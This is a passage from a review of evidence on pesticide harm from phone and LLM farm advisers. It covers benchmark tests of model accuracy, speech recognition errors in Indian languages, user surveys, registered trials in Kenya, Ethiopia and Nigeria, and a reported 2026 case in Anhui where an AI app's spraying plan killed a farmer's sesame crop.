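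Xie and colleagues suggest that farmers in the weaker regions still get most of their information from pesticide sellers, who can now also reach them by phone, while farmers in stronger regions can find better advice online. This is plausible and fits what audits of pesticide shops have found elsewhere. But the study didn't record what advice farmers received, and owning a smartphone doesn't mean using a farm advice service.

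The study can't show that smartphones caused the difference in spending either. The researchers compared each household with itself over time, which removes fixed differences, such as land quality, but not changes that happen together. A family that has a good year, for example, may buy both a smartphone and more pesticide. The researchers also note that smartphone households are better off and more willing to take risks.

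They tried to get around this with an instrumental variable, a factor that affects whether a household has a smartphone but has no other connection to its pesticide use. They chose the share of other households in the village with smartphones. But that share could easily be connected to pesticide use in another way, because households in a village that is getting richer or switching to vegetables may buy more smartphones and more pesticide at the same time.

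Spending is also a poor measure of misuse, because it rises when a farmer switches to a safer but more expensive product and falls when a farmer finds the same pesticide cheaper online. For these reasons, the encouraging result from the stronger regions is no more reliable than the worrying one from the weaker regions.

### Would these studies have detected harm?

Even good advice about pests could increase the harm from pesticide. A farmer who gets a text warning of armyworm and giving the best date to spray might spray when she otherwise wouldn't have. That may be worth it if it saves her maize, but both the harm and the maize saved have to be measured.

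| Study | Randomised | Data on practices | Data on health |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uganda, training and texts | Yes | Farmers' reports | Farmers' reports of symptoms |
| Zambia, armyworm texts | Yes | Farmers' reports | None |
| Kenya, 2019 texts | Yes | Farmers' reports | None |
| Kenya, 2020 texts | Yes | Service records and farmers' reports | None |
| Myanmar, texts and lead farmers | Yes | Farmers' reports | None |
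| Rwanda and Uganda, campaigns | No | Farmers' reports | Farmers' reports of symptoms |
| Four countries, pest alerts | No | Farmers' reports | None |
| China, smartphones | No | Farmers' reports of spending | None |

The Ugandan trial could have detected a rise in symptoms, though the researchers were looking for a fall. In the other trials, researchers could have missed extra spraying or even counted it as a success. Goeb and colleagues, for instance, estimated the value of their programme by assuming that every farmer spent an extra dollar on pesticide and adding up the additional maize. They included the price of the pesticide but not any harm to health. The Avaaj Otalo trial in Gujarat found only weak early evidence of lower spending on one dangerous insecticide.

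Purchase records would be the easiest improvement. Researchers could give farmers in both groups discount coupons, as in the lime trials, and see which pesticides they bought and how much. This would show any shift towards more toxic products, but not what dose farmers used or whether they wore gloves.

Laboratory tests of harvested crops could detect banned products and residues above the legal limit. Residues above the limit may mean that a farmer sprayed too much or too close to harvest. Researchers would need to collect samples from both groups without warning, because a farmer who expected a test might wait longer before picking.

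Ssekkadde and colleagues recommend that people who spray have a blood test for cholinesterase, an enzyme that some common insecticides suppress. Normal levels differ between people, so each farmer needs a test before the spraying season and another soon after spraying. A normal result doesn't prove that a farmer was safe, because the test misses many other pesticides, and in Kofod's experiment it found no difference even between farmers who had sprayed chlorpyrifos and those who had sprayed the placebo.

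Clinic records would capture the most serious harm, but they miss most cases. One study in Ecuador, cited by Boedeker and colleagues, estimated that for every 40 poisonings that reached medical care, another 400 possible cases did not.

This makes a trial much harder to run. Suppose that 2% of farmers suffer a serious poisoning each year, and that bad advice would raise this to 3%. If researchers could count every case, the usual error rates would require

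farmers in each group = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.02 × 0.98 + 0.03 × 0.97) / 0.01² ≈ 3,820

If only one case in eleven appears in the records, a trial would have to distinguish rates of about 0.18% and 0.27%, which requires about 43,000 farmers in each group. It would need even more if it assigned whole villages instead of individuals. The Ugandan trial, with about 180 farmers per group, was far too small to detect such an effect. A programme like Zambia's, which texted more than 86,000 people, might be big enough if local clinics recorded pesticide poisonings and the areas where patients lived.

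## How often do LLM advisers give wrong farm advice?

There is no reliable overall figure. In published tests on pests and pesticides, the share of answers that contradicted experts or broke local rules ranged from about 1% to 56%, depending on the model, the documents it had and what the testers counted as an error. Answers that leave out something important are more common than false ones. Most of these scores are for models that companies have since replaced.

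Minkoff, Balasubramanian and colleagues reviewed the benchmarks (standard sets of questions for scoring models) and found "no widely accepted way" to assess whether LLM farm advisers are accurate, relevant or trustworthy. Each team uses its own questions and its own definition of a wrong answer.

### Kinds of error

| Error | Example | Would the farmer notice? |
|---|---|---|
| Vague advice | "Apply fertilizer appropriately" | Usually |
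| Omitted safety step | The right insecticide dose, with no mention of gloves or of how long to wait before harvest | Only if she already knew |
| Wrong dose | 5 ml of insecticide per litre of water instead of 0.5 ml | Seldom before spraying |
| Product not approved locally | An insecticide that is legal only in another country | Perhaps, if no shop stocks it |
| Invented fact | A whitefly virus that doesn't exist | Seldom |
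| Misheard question | "Wheat" transcribed as "village" | Often, unless the answer still sounds plausible |

The errors a farmer can spot mostly waste her time, but a dangerous dose is hard to spot because it sounds as plausible as the right one. A single accuracy score gives both errors the same weight.

### Early tests of ChatGPT

In a 2023 *Nature Food* study, Tzachor, Devare and co-authors tested ChatGPT on farm questions from Africa. When they asked how Nigerian cassava farmers should control weeds, some answers were too general and didn't say what to do at each stage of growth. Others recommended materials that smallholders might not be able to afford. Koo, Devare and King describe the answers as "not technically inaccurate, but not particularly helpful" in *Can we trust AI to generate agricultural extension advisories?*

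*Be Wary of Relying on Chat GPT for Agricultural Questions*, an article from the University of California's UC Weed Science, summarizes the same study more harshly, reporting "significant inaccuracies" that could lead to crop losses. Devare co-wrote the study, so the milder account is probably the better guide to the cassava answers, though it covers only that one example.

The Californian article also describes a small test from 2024, in which its author asked ChatGPT which insecticides are registered for armyworms in California's water-seeded rice. ChatGPT named six, but only one was in use there. The others were not used in California, not used against armyworms, or no longer on sale. This was one informal question to a model that is now old, but it is an easy mistake for an LLM to make, because LLMs learn from text written all over the world, while the list of legal pesticides varies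 by country or state and changes over time.

*Pezego-HITL*, published in July 2026, reports a much larger test. The researchers simulated 1,240 pest reports from two regions of Ghana and checked whether the models' advice followed local rules, such as using only registered ingredients. GPT-5.4-nano, a small and cheap OpenAI model, met every rule in 62% of cases on its own and in 71% when it could search a set of documents. The figures for a smaller open model were 44% and 53%.

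These figures are rough, because another language model did the marking. When the researchers compared its verdicts with those of Ghanaian extension officers on 135 reports from training sessions, it missed 3 of the 19 drafts the officers had corrected. The 62% also comes from a model built for speed, and a larger one might be more accurate about Ghana's rules.

The 19 corrections show what people who know the area thought was wrong with the full system's drafts. Sixteen involved the choice of product or the dose, and nine involved safety steps (some drafts needed both). But many added details, such as a local brand name or the exact amount per sprayer, so the corrections don't show that 14% of the drafts were dangerous.

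### How Digital Green scores an answer

The complaint about vague answers is partly out of date, because developers now train models on local advice or give them local documents. Digital Green's 2026 paper on fine-tuning (further training of an existing model) measured how much this helps. It starts from a golden answer, which an agronomist has written or corrected. A language model splits the golden answer into single facts, such as "apply the first urea dose of 60 kg per hectare 21 days after transplanting". It splits the adviser's answer in the same way and then matches the two lists by meaning, so "three weeks" counts as "21 days". Singh and colleagues then calculate two scores:

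recall = golden facts that appear in the answer / all golden facts

precision = facts in the answer that match a golden fact / all facts in the answer

The paper's example about brown planthopper, a rice pest, illustrates that these scores don't show which facts an answer leaves out. The facts are to spray imidacloprid at 0.5 ml per litre, aim at the base of the plants, spray in the cool of the day, wear gloves and a mask, wait 14 days before harvest, and store the product away from children. Suppose these six facts make up the golden answer, and an adviser gives only the first three. Its precision is 100% because everything it said was true, but its recall is 50% because it left out all three safety steps. An answer that gave only the safety steps, with no dose, would get the same scores.

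The main test used 1,197 questions from Bihar.

| Model | Recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o Mini | 26.2% | 64.3% |
| GPT-4o Mini, fine-tuned | 50.3% | 53.3% |
| GPT-4o | 28.5% | 64.9% |
| GPT-4o, fine-tuned | 51.1% | 52.2% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 42.1% | 56.2% |
| Llama 3 8B | 13.4% | 94.2% |

Low recall means that the model's answers omitted facts. The average golden answer in the data has 9.2 facts, so GPT-4o Mini's answers included about 2.4 of them before fine-tuning and 4.6 after. A model could score 26% on recall even if its answers contained nothing false. Llama 3 8B, a small open model, had the highest precision in the table because its answers contained very few claims.

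An adviser can score low on precision without saying anything false, because a true and useful tip counts against it if the agronomist didn't think of it. After fine-tuning, nearly half of GPT-4o Mini's facts matched nothing in the golden answer, but the score doesn't measure how many of those were false. Singh and colleagues consider the loss of precision acceptable because leaving out a dose or a safety step is more dangerous than including something marginal. That is reasonable if most of the unmatched facts are true.

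In a blind comparison on 308 questions, agronomists preferred the fuller answers from the fine-tuned version of GPT-4o Mini 66% of the time.

More training data didn't always improve recall. Singh and colleagues reached 50.3% by fine-tuning on about 12,000 examples that experts had checked. With 62,000 examples, many of them machine-written, recall fell to 23.6%, lower than with no fine-tuning. With 130,000, it recovered to 43.8%.

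Results also varied by subject. On a score that balances recall and precision, the fine-tuned model got 64% for maize pests and 23% for when to harvest vegetables. Each combination of crop and topic had only about 11 questions, so the exact figures mean little, but an adviser that is good on one crop may not be good on another.

### Three contradictions in 200 questions

The paper's best evidence on false advice is its count of contradictions, which are answers that conflict with the reference (golden) answer. Recommending 5 ml of imidacloprid per litre instead of 0.5 ml would be a severe contradiction. On 200 pesticide questions, the contradiction rate was 3.2% (about six contradictions) for the original models and 1.4% (about three) for fine-tuned models with a second layer that rewrites the facts as a friendly reply.

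The paper doesn't make clear whether these percentages are shares of facts or of questions. A footnote discusses them alongside the number of facts per answer, which suggests facts. But the counts fit only a share of the 200 questions, since 1.4% of 200 is 2.8 and 3.2% is 6.4. If each answer contained just four facts, 1.4% of the facts would be about 11 contradictions, not three.

Treated as a share of questions, both rates are very uncertain. With three contradictions in 200, the 95% interval for the true rate runs from about 0.3% to 4.3%. With six, it runs from 1.1% to 6.4%. Even if both systems were equally prone to contradictions, nine of them would split at least as unevenly as six to three about half the time. To detect a real difference between 3.2% and 1.4% at the usual error rates, a test would need

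questions per system = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.032 × 0.968 + 0.014 × 0.986) / 0.018² ≈ 1,080

Singh and colleagues rightly call the result preliminary. It doesn't show that fine-tuning makes pesticide advice safer, though it may well do so.

FarmerChat alone has given millions of answers, so even a rate as low as 1.4% matters. Over a million pesticide questions, it would mean 14,000 answers that contradict an agronomist, with a 95% interval of about 3,000 to 43,000.

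Most of these contradictions might be harmless. Doses more than twice the recommended amount turned up at most twice in any version of the test. But one such case in 200 would mean 5,000 in a million. Even a version with none in 200 could have a true rate of up to 1.5%, by the rule of three.

The count also misses some errors. It includes only contradictions of the golden answer, so it misses invented claims about anything the golden answer doesn't cover. It also misses omissions, such as not mentioning gloves. Two different methods of reaching the same goal don't count as a contradiction, so the check might also pass an answer that recommends a banned insecticide if the agronomist had recommended something else.

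These gaps make it hard to compare the adviser with a pesticide shop. The audit that found Andean sellers got 52% of doses wrong checked every dose against a datasheet, while Digital Green counted only direct conflicts to get its 1.4%.

### A stricter test in Bengali

Reza, Nimi and Shahid (2026) came closer to the Andean standard in *KrishokChat*. They built a set of Bengali questions from 284 official farming publications in Bangladesh. They counted treatment advice as correct only if the chemical, dose and unit all matched the source. They tested models without a source passage, then compared the results with those of the same models given the correct passage.

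| Model | Correct, from memory | Invented chemical content, from memory | Correct, with the passage | Invented chemical content, with the passage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 | 43.6% | 15.9% | 51.7% | 4.9% |
| Gemma 4 26B | 38.7% | 9.8% | 54.1% | 4.1% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 32.9% | 9.5% | 49.8% | 7.0% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 13.3% | 2.0% | 41.3% | 4.6% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 12.4% | 1.7% | 30.6% | 5.5% |

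From memory, the best model gave a fully correct treatment less than half the time. About 16% of its answers contained chemical content that the source didn't support. Most of the remaining 40% or so left something out, though under the exact-match rule, a correct dose in a different unit would also count as wrong.

The results with the passage are more worrying because many AI farm advisers rely on retrieval. Even when given the right passage, the models added unsupported chemical content to 4% to 7% of answers. A live service would probably do worse, since its search sometimes retrieves the wrong passage. The two smallest models invented more with the passage than without it. They had mostly avoided specifics when answering from memory, and the passage led them to give specific answers.

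Reza and colleagues also fine-tuned a small model. It did better on general farming questions but was no more accurate on treatments than the best of the other models. In an exploratory test, it refused unsafe requests less often than before fine-tuning. Fine-tuning helped much more in Digital Green's test, so the benefit seems to depend on the model and the training data.

Real farmers' questions were harder still. Reza and colleagues had the models answer 350 questions from memory, drawn from field interviews, Facebook groups and an advice website. Unsupported content appeared in 38% of Gemini's answers and 41% of those from the researchers' own model. Some of that content may have been true, because a correct answer can go beyond the official passage chosen as the standard. They also warn that their main score for these questions is based on shared words, so a correct answer worded differently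 scores lower.

### Invented insects, viruses and hedgerows

LLMs might be especially useful for advice on controlling pests without chemicals, because most shops have little to sell a farmer who wants to avoid pesticide. Wyckhuys (2025), in *General-purpose AI models can generate actionable knowledge on agroecological crop protection*, tested the free versions of ChatGPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1 in June and July 2025. He asked them how well natural enemies, plant extracts and farming practices control nine major pests, weeds and diseases.

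Both models made up information about pest control. DeepSeek described a virus of the silverleaf whitefly that scientists have never found, and supplied references for it. Both models claimed that two microorganisms kill most whiteflies, although there is no record of either affecting the insect. DeepSeek also reported that planting hedgerows cut bollworm numbers by 85–87% in the laboratory, which is impossible because hedgerows can't be planted there.

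LLM advisers also left out relevant information. When Wyckhuys asked ChatGPT how to control the diamondback moth, a cabbage pest, in the field, it did not mention predatory insects and named only one useful microorganism.

But the models got the broad picture about right. They estimated that predators can reduce the three insect pests by roughly 73–85% in the field, close to a published average of 73%. Wyckhuys concludes that such general information could help farmers move away from pesticide, provided experts check it.

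That is fair for general advice, such as telling a farmer that she can often rely on predators. It is less reassuring for a farmer choosing a particular product. The two models' field figures for the same treatments were almost unrelated, so at least one model must often have been wrong.

Wyckhuys rates DeepSeek higher, partly because its laboratory and field figures were consistent with each other. This is weak evidence, since a model could also produce consistent figures by making up the laboratory one and reducing it by a fifth for the field. The test doesn't give an overall error rate, and its long instructions for reviewing scientific papers were nothing like a farmer's question.

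### When the software mishears the farmer

The tests described so far used written questions, but many farmers speak theirs. In *Benchmarking Automatic Speech Recognition for Indian Languages in Agricultural Contexts*, Chandrashekar, Singh and Pedapudi (2026) tested ten speech recognition systems on 10,934 FarmerChat recordings made between June 2024 and February 2025. They then had GPT-4o compare the transcripts from the most accurate system in each language with what the speakers had said.

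| Language | Word error rate | Transcripts that would lead to different advice | Unusable transcripts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hindi | 16.2% | 18.2% | 18.4% |
| Telugu | 33.2% | 15.1% | 11.9% |
| Odia | 35.1% | 28.3% | 21.9% |

The farmer would probably get the wrong advice for about 37% of Hindi recordings, 27% of Telugu ones and half of those in Odia (the sum of the last two columns). The researchers didn't check GPT-4o's ratings against human ones. Hindi has half as many word errors as Telugu but, oddly, more unusable transcripts. Telugu questions tend to be shorter, which may explain some of the difference.

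Many mistakes were in the most important words. The Hindi word for wheat, *gehun*, became *gaon*, a village. *Dava*, which can mean a pesticide, became *dabav*, or pressure, 200 times across the systems. *Ekad*, an acre, sometimes became *ek*, or "one", which would remove the unit of area from a question about how much to spray per acre.

Choosing a system by the usual unweighted error rate can mean choosing one that is worse at recognising crops and pests. Chandrashekar and colleagues also calculated a weighted rate, in which words for crops, pests and farming practices count four times as much as ordinary words. In Hindi, Google's system had the lowest unweighted rate, at 16.2%, but its weighted rate was 24.5%. Gemini 2.5 Pro had an unweighted rate of 18.5% and a weighted rate of 13.3%.

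Speech recognition errors add to errors in the advice itself. Suppose an adviser gives good answers to 95% of the questions it recognizes correctly and to none of the others. With the Telugu figures, only about 69% of spoken questions would get a good answer (0.95 × 0.73). Farmers would notice some of the failures and ask again, so fewer than 31% should end up with bad advice.

Smaller languages are harder still. In Kenya, the AIEP teams collected 275 hours of speech from more than 500 farmers and used the validated part to train a speech recognition model for Gikuyu. The model was the best available at the time, but when the teams connected it to translation software, much of the meaning was lost. Collis and colleagues suspect that accent marks on certain vowels caused the problem, because Gikuyu has no standard spelling and the translation changed substantially depending on which marks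 the transcript used.

### Why some tests give much higher marks

LLMs look far more reliable in some other tests. AIEP compiled 114 English questions, some chosen by agronomists and others taken from the most common of nearly 29,000 user questions. The agronomists rated answers from several LLMs for correctness, completeness, relevance, clarity and whether a farmer could act on them. They rated the LLMs "very highly", with no statistically significant differences between models.

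This is compatible with the worse results elsewhere, because two dangerous doses among 114 answers would hardly change an average rating. Even if none of the 114 had been dangerous, the true rate could still be as high as 2.6%, by the rule of three. The questions were also in written English, so no speech or translation software could introduce errors.

AIEP's agronomists also found it hard to write non-trivial questions with one right answer. The right amount of fertiliser depends on what grew on the plot before, how much the farmer has already applied and what she can afford. An agronomist can therefore give full marks to an answer that is wrong for the farmer who asked, and marking against a fixed standard can fail advice that would have suited her.

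Exam questions avoid this difficulty, and models do very well on them. *AgroLLM* (Ravindran, Skarga-Bandurova and colleagues, 2026) reports that GPT-4o Mini scored 95.2% on 504 agriculture questions, though the paper also gives the figure as 93.6%. The same model included only 26.2% of the golden facts in Digital Green's test. It had help in the exam, where it could search 19 textbooks and a program checked its answers against rules taken from them. The two scores also measure different things, because a textbook question specifies the information needed, while a farmer who asks what to spray may not know to ask about gloves as well.

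Nearly all of these scores are for older models. Digital Green tested models such as GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro, Wyckhuys used ChatGPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1, and the model that did best from memory in the Bengali test was a version of Gemini 2.5. The Ghanaian test included GPT-5.4-nano, which is newer but small. None of the tests covers the strongest models available in late 2026, which would probably invent and omit less.

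A more capable model should know general agronomy better, because thousands of textbooks cover it. Its improvement on pesticides is harder to predict, because whether a product is legal in Ghana this season may depend on a register that changed after the model was trained. The model would still have to look that up.

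## What has happened to farmers who followed LLM advice?

Most farmers who use LLM advisers say they trust the advice and act on it, but that doesn't show whether the advice improves their harvests. Randomised trials in Kenya, Ethiopia and Nigeria should provide better evidence from 2027. In July 2026, a farmer in China lost about 10 hectares of sesame after following a spraying plan from an AI app.

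### What users tell interviewers

The survey company 60 Decibels interviewed 450 Kenyan users of FarmerChat, in partnership with Digital Green, for *Smallholder farmers are following AI recommendations*. Of these users, 99% called the recommendations trustworthy, and seven in ten said they had applied one in the past 30 days. FarmerChat was the first service of its kind for 83% of them, and 87% knew of no good alternative. Women were more likely than men to say that it met all their farming needs (51% against 37%).

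A 99% trust rating suggests that few users are matching their trust to FarmerChat's accuracy. Digital Green's own tests of its models suggest that FarmerChat is better on some subjects than others, and if so, some users should have doubts. However, a farmer can fairly call an adviser trustworthy without thinking it is always right.

The survey's best feature is its check on whether farmers followed the advice. 60 Decibels took each farmer's last three questions, and FarmerChat's answers, from Digital Green's records. The interviewers, who saw only the questions, asked each farmer whether she remembered them and what she had done. 60 Decibels then compared her account with the advice. Almost all the farmers (96%) remembered at least one question, and 66% said they had acted on the answer. Among those who said they had acted, 80% described something that at least partly matched the advice.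 If the 66% is a share of everyone interviewed, about 53% of the farmers interviewed gave an account that at least partly matched (0.66 × 0.80).

This is better than asking farmers whether they followed the advice, because the interviewer couldn't give away the right answer. But a match doesn't show that the advice changed what the farmer did, since a farmer who asks about weeding her beans was probably going to weed them anyway. A partial match can also hide a serious mistake, such as using the right pesticide at the wrong dose. One in five of those who acted described something that didn't match the advice. They may have forgotten it, misunderstood it or sensibly adapted it.

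60 Decibels also asked more than 800 users of the AIEP prototypes in Kenya and Bihar how likely they were to recommend the service, on a scale from 0 to 10. The net promoter score is the percentage who answer 9 or 10 minus the percentage who answer 6 or less. The prototypes scored about 60, according to Collis and colleagues, compared with benchmarks for digital farm services of 46 worldwide, 40 in Bihar and 26 in Kenya.

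The complaints in that survey are more informative than the score. About a third of farmers said the information was not easy to understand, and farmers with less education were more likely to say so. The share of all smallholders who would say this is probably higher, because 30% of the people surveyed had a university degree or other higher qualification. Users who wouldn't recommend a service mostly said its information was incomplete or not relevant enough. Half of the farmers who hadn't applied the advice said they couldn't afford or find the inputs.

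Neither survey can show that the advice helped farmers, mainly because both covered people who use the services. Suppose 1,000 farmers try an adviser. Its advice ruins a crop for 30 of them, who delete it. Another 570 find it useless and stop using it, and 400 keep using it. Anyone who interviews those 400 will hear almost nothing but praise, whether or not the other 30 lost a crop.

Farmers who keep using the advice may not know whether they have benefited either. In the Avaaj Otalo trial, farmers' trust in phone advice rose sharply, but their yields and profits didn't clearly change. Collis and colleagues call their survey a "first encouraging" result and say the next step is to measure yields and livelihoods rigorously.

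### Virtual Agronomist and the 1.4- to 1.9-fold yields

Virtual Agronomist, a tool from the organisation iSDA, uses soil data and a GPT model to give farmers fertiliser plans and other advice. Wyckhuys, citing a 2025 paper by Shepherd and colleagues, writes that it raises Kenyan farmers' yields 1.4- to 1.9-fold for $1.50 a season. This is the most striking claim about harvests, but he mentions it in passing and doesn't explain how the yields were measured or which farmers served as the comparison.

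The comparison matters here because a gain of 40% to 90% is far larger than randomised trials of digital advice have found. RiceAdvice's fertiliser plans raised yields by 7%, and the average gain from digital advice is about 4%.

A very large gain is possible, because maize on poor soil can respond strongly to fertiliser. A farmer who had used hardly any might harvest much more after following a good plan. But most of that gain would come from the fertiliser, and $1.50 can hardly cover its cost. The farmer needs to know how much money she has left after paying for it.

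A comparison of the same farmers before and after they signed up could also produce a figure like this with no help from the advice. Farmers are more likely to look for advice after a bad season, and a bad season usually gives way to a better one. Take a farmer whose harvest was 30% below her normal level when she signed up. If the next one is merely normal, her yield has risen by a factor of

1 / 0.7 ≈ 1.43

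which is already at the bottom of the claimed range. Comparing users with their neighbours would avoid this problem but bring in another, since the farmers who sign up for a fertiliser plan are probably the ones who were about to buy fertiliser.

Wyckhuys also objects to the tool's promotion of insecticide-coated seed and overhead spraying with neonicotinoids, which he considers a notable departure from global best practice. Neonicotinoids are insecticides that spread through the whole plant, and they can harm bees and the insects that eat pests. A farmer who plants coated seed is also using insecticide before she knows whether the pest will come.

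Agronomists don't all share his standard. Digital Green's example of a good answer about brown planthopper includes imidacloprid, which is also a neonicotinoid. Better yield data wouldn't settle the disagreement, because researchers who weighed only a farmer's maize would record a larger harvest as a success even if her neighbour's beans lost their pollinators.

### Three trials under way

Researchers have registered several randomised trials of LLM advisers, publishing the designs and planned outcome measures in advance. This makes it harder to report only favourable results.

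Two of them study FarmerChat. *Improving smallholder agriculture with generative AI* (Abate, 2025) is a registered trial in 600 villages in Nakuru County, Kenya, due to end in March 2027. In half the villages, the team helps farmers install FarmerChat and gives them tips on asking it questions. Half of the villages in each group also get a short video about a local farmer, which the researchers hope will raise viewers' ambitions and get them thinking about new ways of farming.

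The second FarmerChat trial covers 317 kebeles, Ethiopia's smallest administrative units, in the Oromia region. In *Leveraging the Transformational Potential of AI to Empower Small-Scale Farmers in Ethiopia*, Abate and colleagues (2026) plan to train government extension agents to use the app in two groups of kebeles. In one group, they will also encourage the agents to sign up farmers. This design can show whether an LLM adviser is more useful when used by an agent, who might spot a bad answer, or by the farmer. The trial runs until January 2028.

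In the third trial, described in *AI Advisory, Risk Communication, and Investment under Uncertainty*, Chamberlin, Gebrekidan and Oyinbo (2026) are giving a chatbot to maize farmers in 240 villages in northern Nigeria. One version recommends a fertiliser package and gives a single estimate of its return. The other versions also explain how much the return could vary with harvests and prices.

| Trial | Groups | Outcomes | Separate measure of harm |
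|---|---|---|---|
| Kenya, 3,000 farmers | FarmerChat; video; both; neither | Use of extension, knowledge, adoption, decision-making; also production, income and food security | None listed |
| Ethiopia, about 2,600 farmers | Agents trained; agents trained and encouraged to sign up farmers; neither | Use of FarmerChat, knowledge, confidence, adoption, productivity; also food security and anxiety about technology | None listed |
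| Nigeria, 1,680 households | Chatbot with single estimates; chatbot with risk information; the same plus a video; the same plus an investment game | Fertiliser investment, trust and satisfaction, yield, gross margin; also use of the chatbot and understanding of risk | None listed |

The Nigerian trial can't show whether the chatbot is better than nothing, because every group gets it. But it does address a weakness of farm advice. Returns vary so much with the rain that a farmer who hears only the average may borrow for fertiliser and be unable to repay. If farmers who hear about the risk spend less, that could be a good result, even though it would count as a failure in a campaign to promote lime or fertiliser.

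The Kenyan trial is large enough to test big claims about yields. About 1,500 farmers will have access to FarmerChat and 1,500 won't. If farmers in the same village have somewhat similar harvests (a correlation of 0.1, with five farmers per village), the usual error rates give

smallest detectable gain = (1.96 + 0.84) × √(2 × 1.4 / 1,500) ≈ 0.12 standard deviations

The 1.4 is the allowance for similar harvests. If the standard deviation of yields is 30% to 55% of their mean, as on Ugandan maize plots, 0.12 standard deviations is a gain of about 4% to 7%. A 40% gain among users would be detectable even if only one farmer in five used the app. A 4% gain could easily go undetected, especially if many farmers install the app and forget about it.

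The Ethiopian trial is less sensitive. According to its registration, it could reliably detect only changes in farm revenue of at least 21%. For the share of farmers using chemical fertiliser, which starts at 45%, the registration gives the smallest detectable change as both 0.17 standard deviations and 3.5 percentage points. These figures don't seem to agree, because the standard deviation of a yes-or-no outcome at 45% is about 50 points, and 0.17 of that is about 8.5 points. The sample size fits the larger figure better, since detecting a 3.5-point change would normally take more than 3,000 farmers per group, and this trial has fewer than 900. The lime texts raised uptake by only 2 points, so FarmerChat could have an effect several times as large and still produce no significant result.

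### Would the trials notice harm?

All three trials will measure farmers' production or returns, so in principle they could show that an adviser makes farmers poorer on average. They are much less likely to detect serious harm to a few. If bad advice destroyed the crop of one farmer in a hundred, average yields would fall by 1%, well below what even the Kenyan trial can detect.

Counting ruined crops directly would help, but the Kenyan trial could still miss a small increase. If 5% of farmers in the control group lose most of a crop in a normal year, the researchers could reliably detect a rise to about 7.5% with 1,500 farmers in each group, but not a rise to 6%. Among FarmerChat's 1.6 million farmers, a one-percentage-point rise would mean 16,000 more people losing most of a crop.

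The researchers could look beyond averages by asking every farmer whether she had lost a crop or fallen ill after spraying, then checking what FarmerChat had told her. The Ethiopian team already plans to use data from the app. If the records showed that FarmerChat had recommended a herbicide and the crop then died, an agronomist could judge that case without a control group. The Nigerian team could use its figures on gross margin (revenue minus the cost of inputs) to report how many farmers in each group lost money.

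Averages can also hide losses among some farmers. The AIEP survey gives some reason to expect this, since a third of users had trouble understanding the information. As a hypothetical example, if yields rose 10% for the two-thirds who understood the advice and fell 10% for the third who didn't, the average gain would be 3.3%, and the deployer could truthfully announce that the service raises yields. The farmers who lost would probably be the less educated ones, whom these services are supposed to help most.

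Splits like this are hard to confirm in a trial, because the margin of error for the difference in effect between two halves of a sample is twice as wide as for the overall effect. The Kenyan trial can detect an overall gain of 4% to 7%, but it could reliably detect a difference in effect between two equal groups only if that difference were at least about 7% to 13%.

A smaller Kenyan study will test a service that includes input suppliers. J-PAL's *LLM-Powered Digital Advisory Services for Agripreneurs and Smallholders* describes a pilot running from February 2026 to January 2027. Farmers get a WhatsApp chatbot, and "agripreneurs", local entrepreneurs who supply inputs and advice, get notifications and summaries based on how farmers use it. The research team is working with OCP Kenya, part of a fertiliser group. If a farmer asks about yellow leaves and the agripreneur brings the right fertiliser,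 that solves the supply problem that stopped many AIEP users from acting. It also gives the agripreneur, who has stock to sell, an early sales lead. The pilot compares the whole package with business as usual, so it can't separate the effect of the advice from that of the supply link, but the researchers plan a full trial with a third group that gets only the advice.

### Ten hectares of sesame

The sesame loss happened to a 67-year-old farmer surnamed Wu in Chuzhou, in the Chinese province of Anhui. The fullest account is 新快报's *农户按AI给的办法喷农药，150亩芝麻苗一夜枯萎* (2026), a newspaper's reprint of a report by Litchi News, whose journalist read Wu's chats with the app. Wu had used the app for more than a year. He doubted its answers at first, but they seemed thorough, and he got into the habit of asking it about everything, including when to spray and fertilise. Eventually he followed its answers without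 question.

*Sesame Died Before the Weeds*, published by Asia Business Daily, reports that on 10 July 2026 a farmer named Wu asked an AI app how to clear weeds from his rice, and then how to get rid of weeds and insects in his sesame at the same time. He added that he wanted to spray by drone. The app produced a plan, labelled complete, for spraying "100 mu" (about 6.7 hectares) of sesame from the air. The plan named two herbicides, haloxyfop and fomesafen, and two insecticides, thiamethoxam and an emamectin compound. Wu mixed them and sprayed the whole field, about 150 mu (10 hectares). By the next day the sesame was dying faster than the weeds.

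Of the four products, only fomesafen seems to have caused the problem. It kills broad-leaved weeds and the sesame growing among them. Haloxyfop, the other herbicide, kills grasses but spares broad-leaved crops such as sesame. Local pesticide shops told the journalist that fomesafen is for soybean fields. An agricultural technician said that farmers can use it around some other crops if they aim it only at the weeds, but that spraying the whole field would kill the crop. A drone sprays the whole field rather than individual weeds. The two herbicides would have made a sensible mixture for soybeans, so the model may have reproduced a soybean recipe, but this is a guess.

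When Wu asked the app what had gone wrong, it named fomesafen as the cause. The model could evidently produce the right fact after the crop had died, but had not applied it when writing the plan. Its explanation isn't independent evidence of the cause, since a chatbot will usually offer some explanation when asked for one. The technicians' account is better evidence because they inspected the field, according to The Star's *AI pest control advice destroys farmer’s entire sesame crop* (2026).

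Wu said a single reminder in the plan to be careful would have prevented the loss. He had never noticed the small print at the top of the chat, which had a warning that AI output could be wrong and that users should check it. The company's customer service staff said the app had no knowledge base of its own and drew on public information from the internet. They logged his loss and promised to look for the source of the error, but this does not settle who will pay for the loss.

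Wu could have asked a person. Anhui has a public farm advice hotline, 12316, whose specialists answer questions about pesticides, according to 百姓关注's *农户照搬AI方案致百亩芝麻一夜枯萎* (2026), a post by a Chinese broadcaster. It is unclear from the reports who sold him the fomesafen, or whether the seller asked what crop it was for. Staff at the shops the journalist visited knew it was wrong for sesame, so a decent pesticide dealer might have given Wu better advice than the AI did.

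Some reported details of the case are uncertain or wrong. The broadcaster's post names the app, but AI Incident Database's *Incident 1654*, an entry in a public catalogue of harm involving AI, says that nobody has publicly confirmed the product or the model. The Star puts the loss at 150,000 yuan, which is exactly 1,000 yuan per mu and so probably a rough estimate based on the area.

Several reports also get the size of the field wrong. The field was 150 mu, which is 10 hectares or about 25 acres, but OECD's *AI-Generated Pesticide Advice Destroys 150 Acres of Sesame in Anhui* (2026) gives it as 150 acres, six times the actual size. The OECD page labels its summary as AI-generated. If a translation program made a similar error in a pesticide recommendation, turning a dose per acre into the same dose per mu, the farmer would spray six times too much.

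### What one case can show

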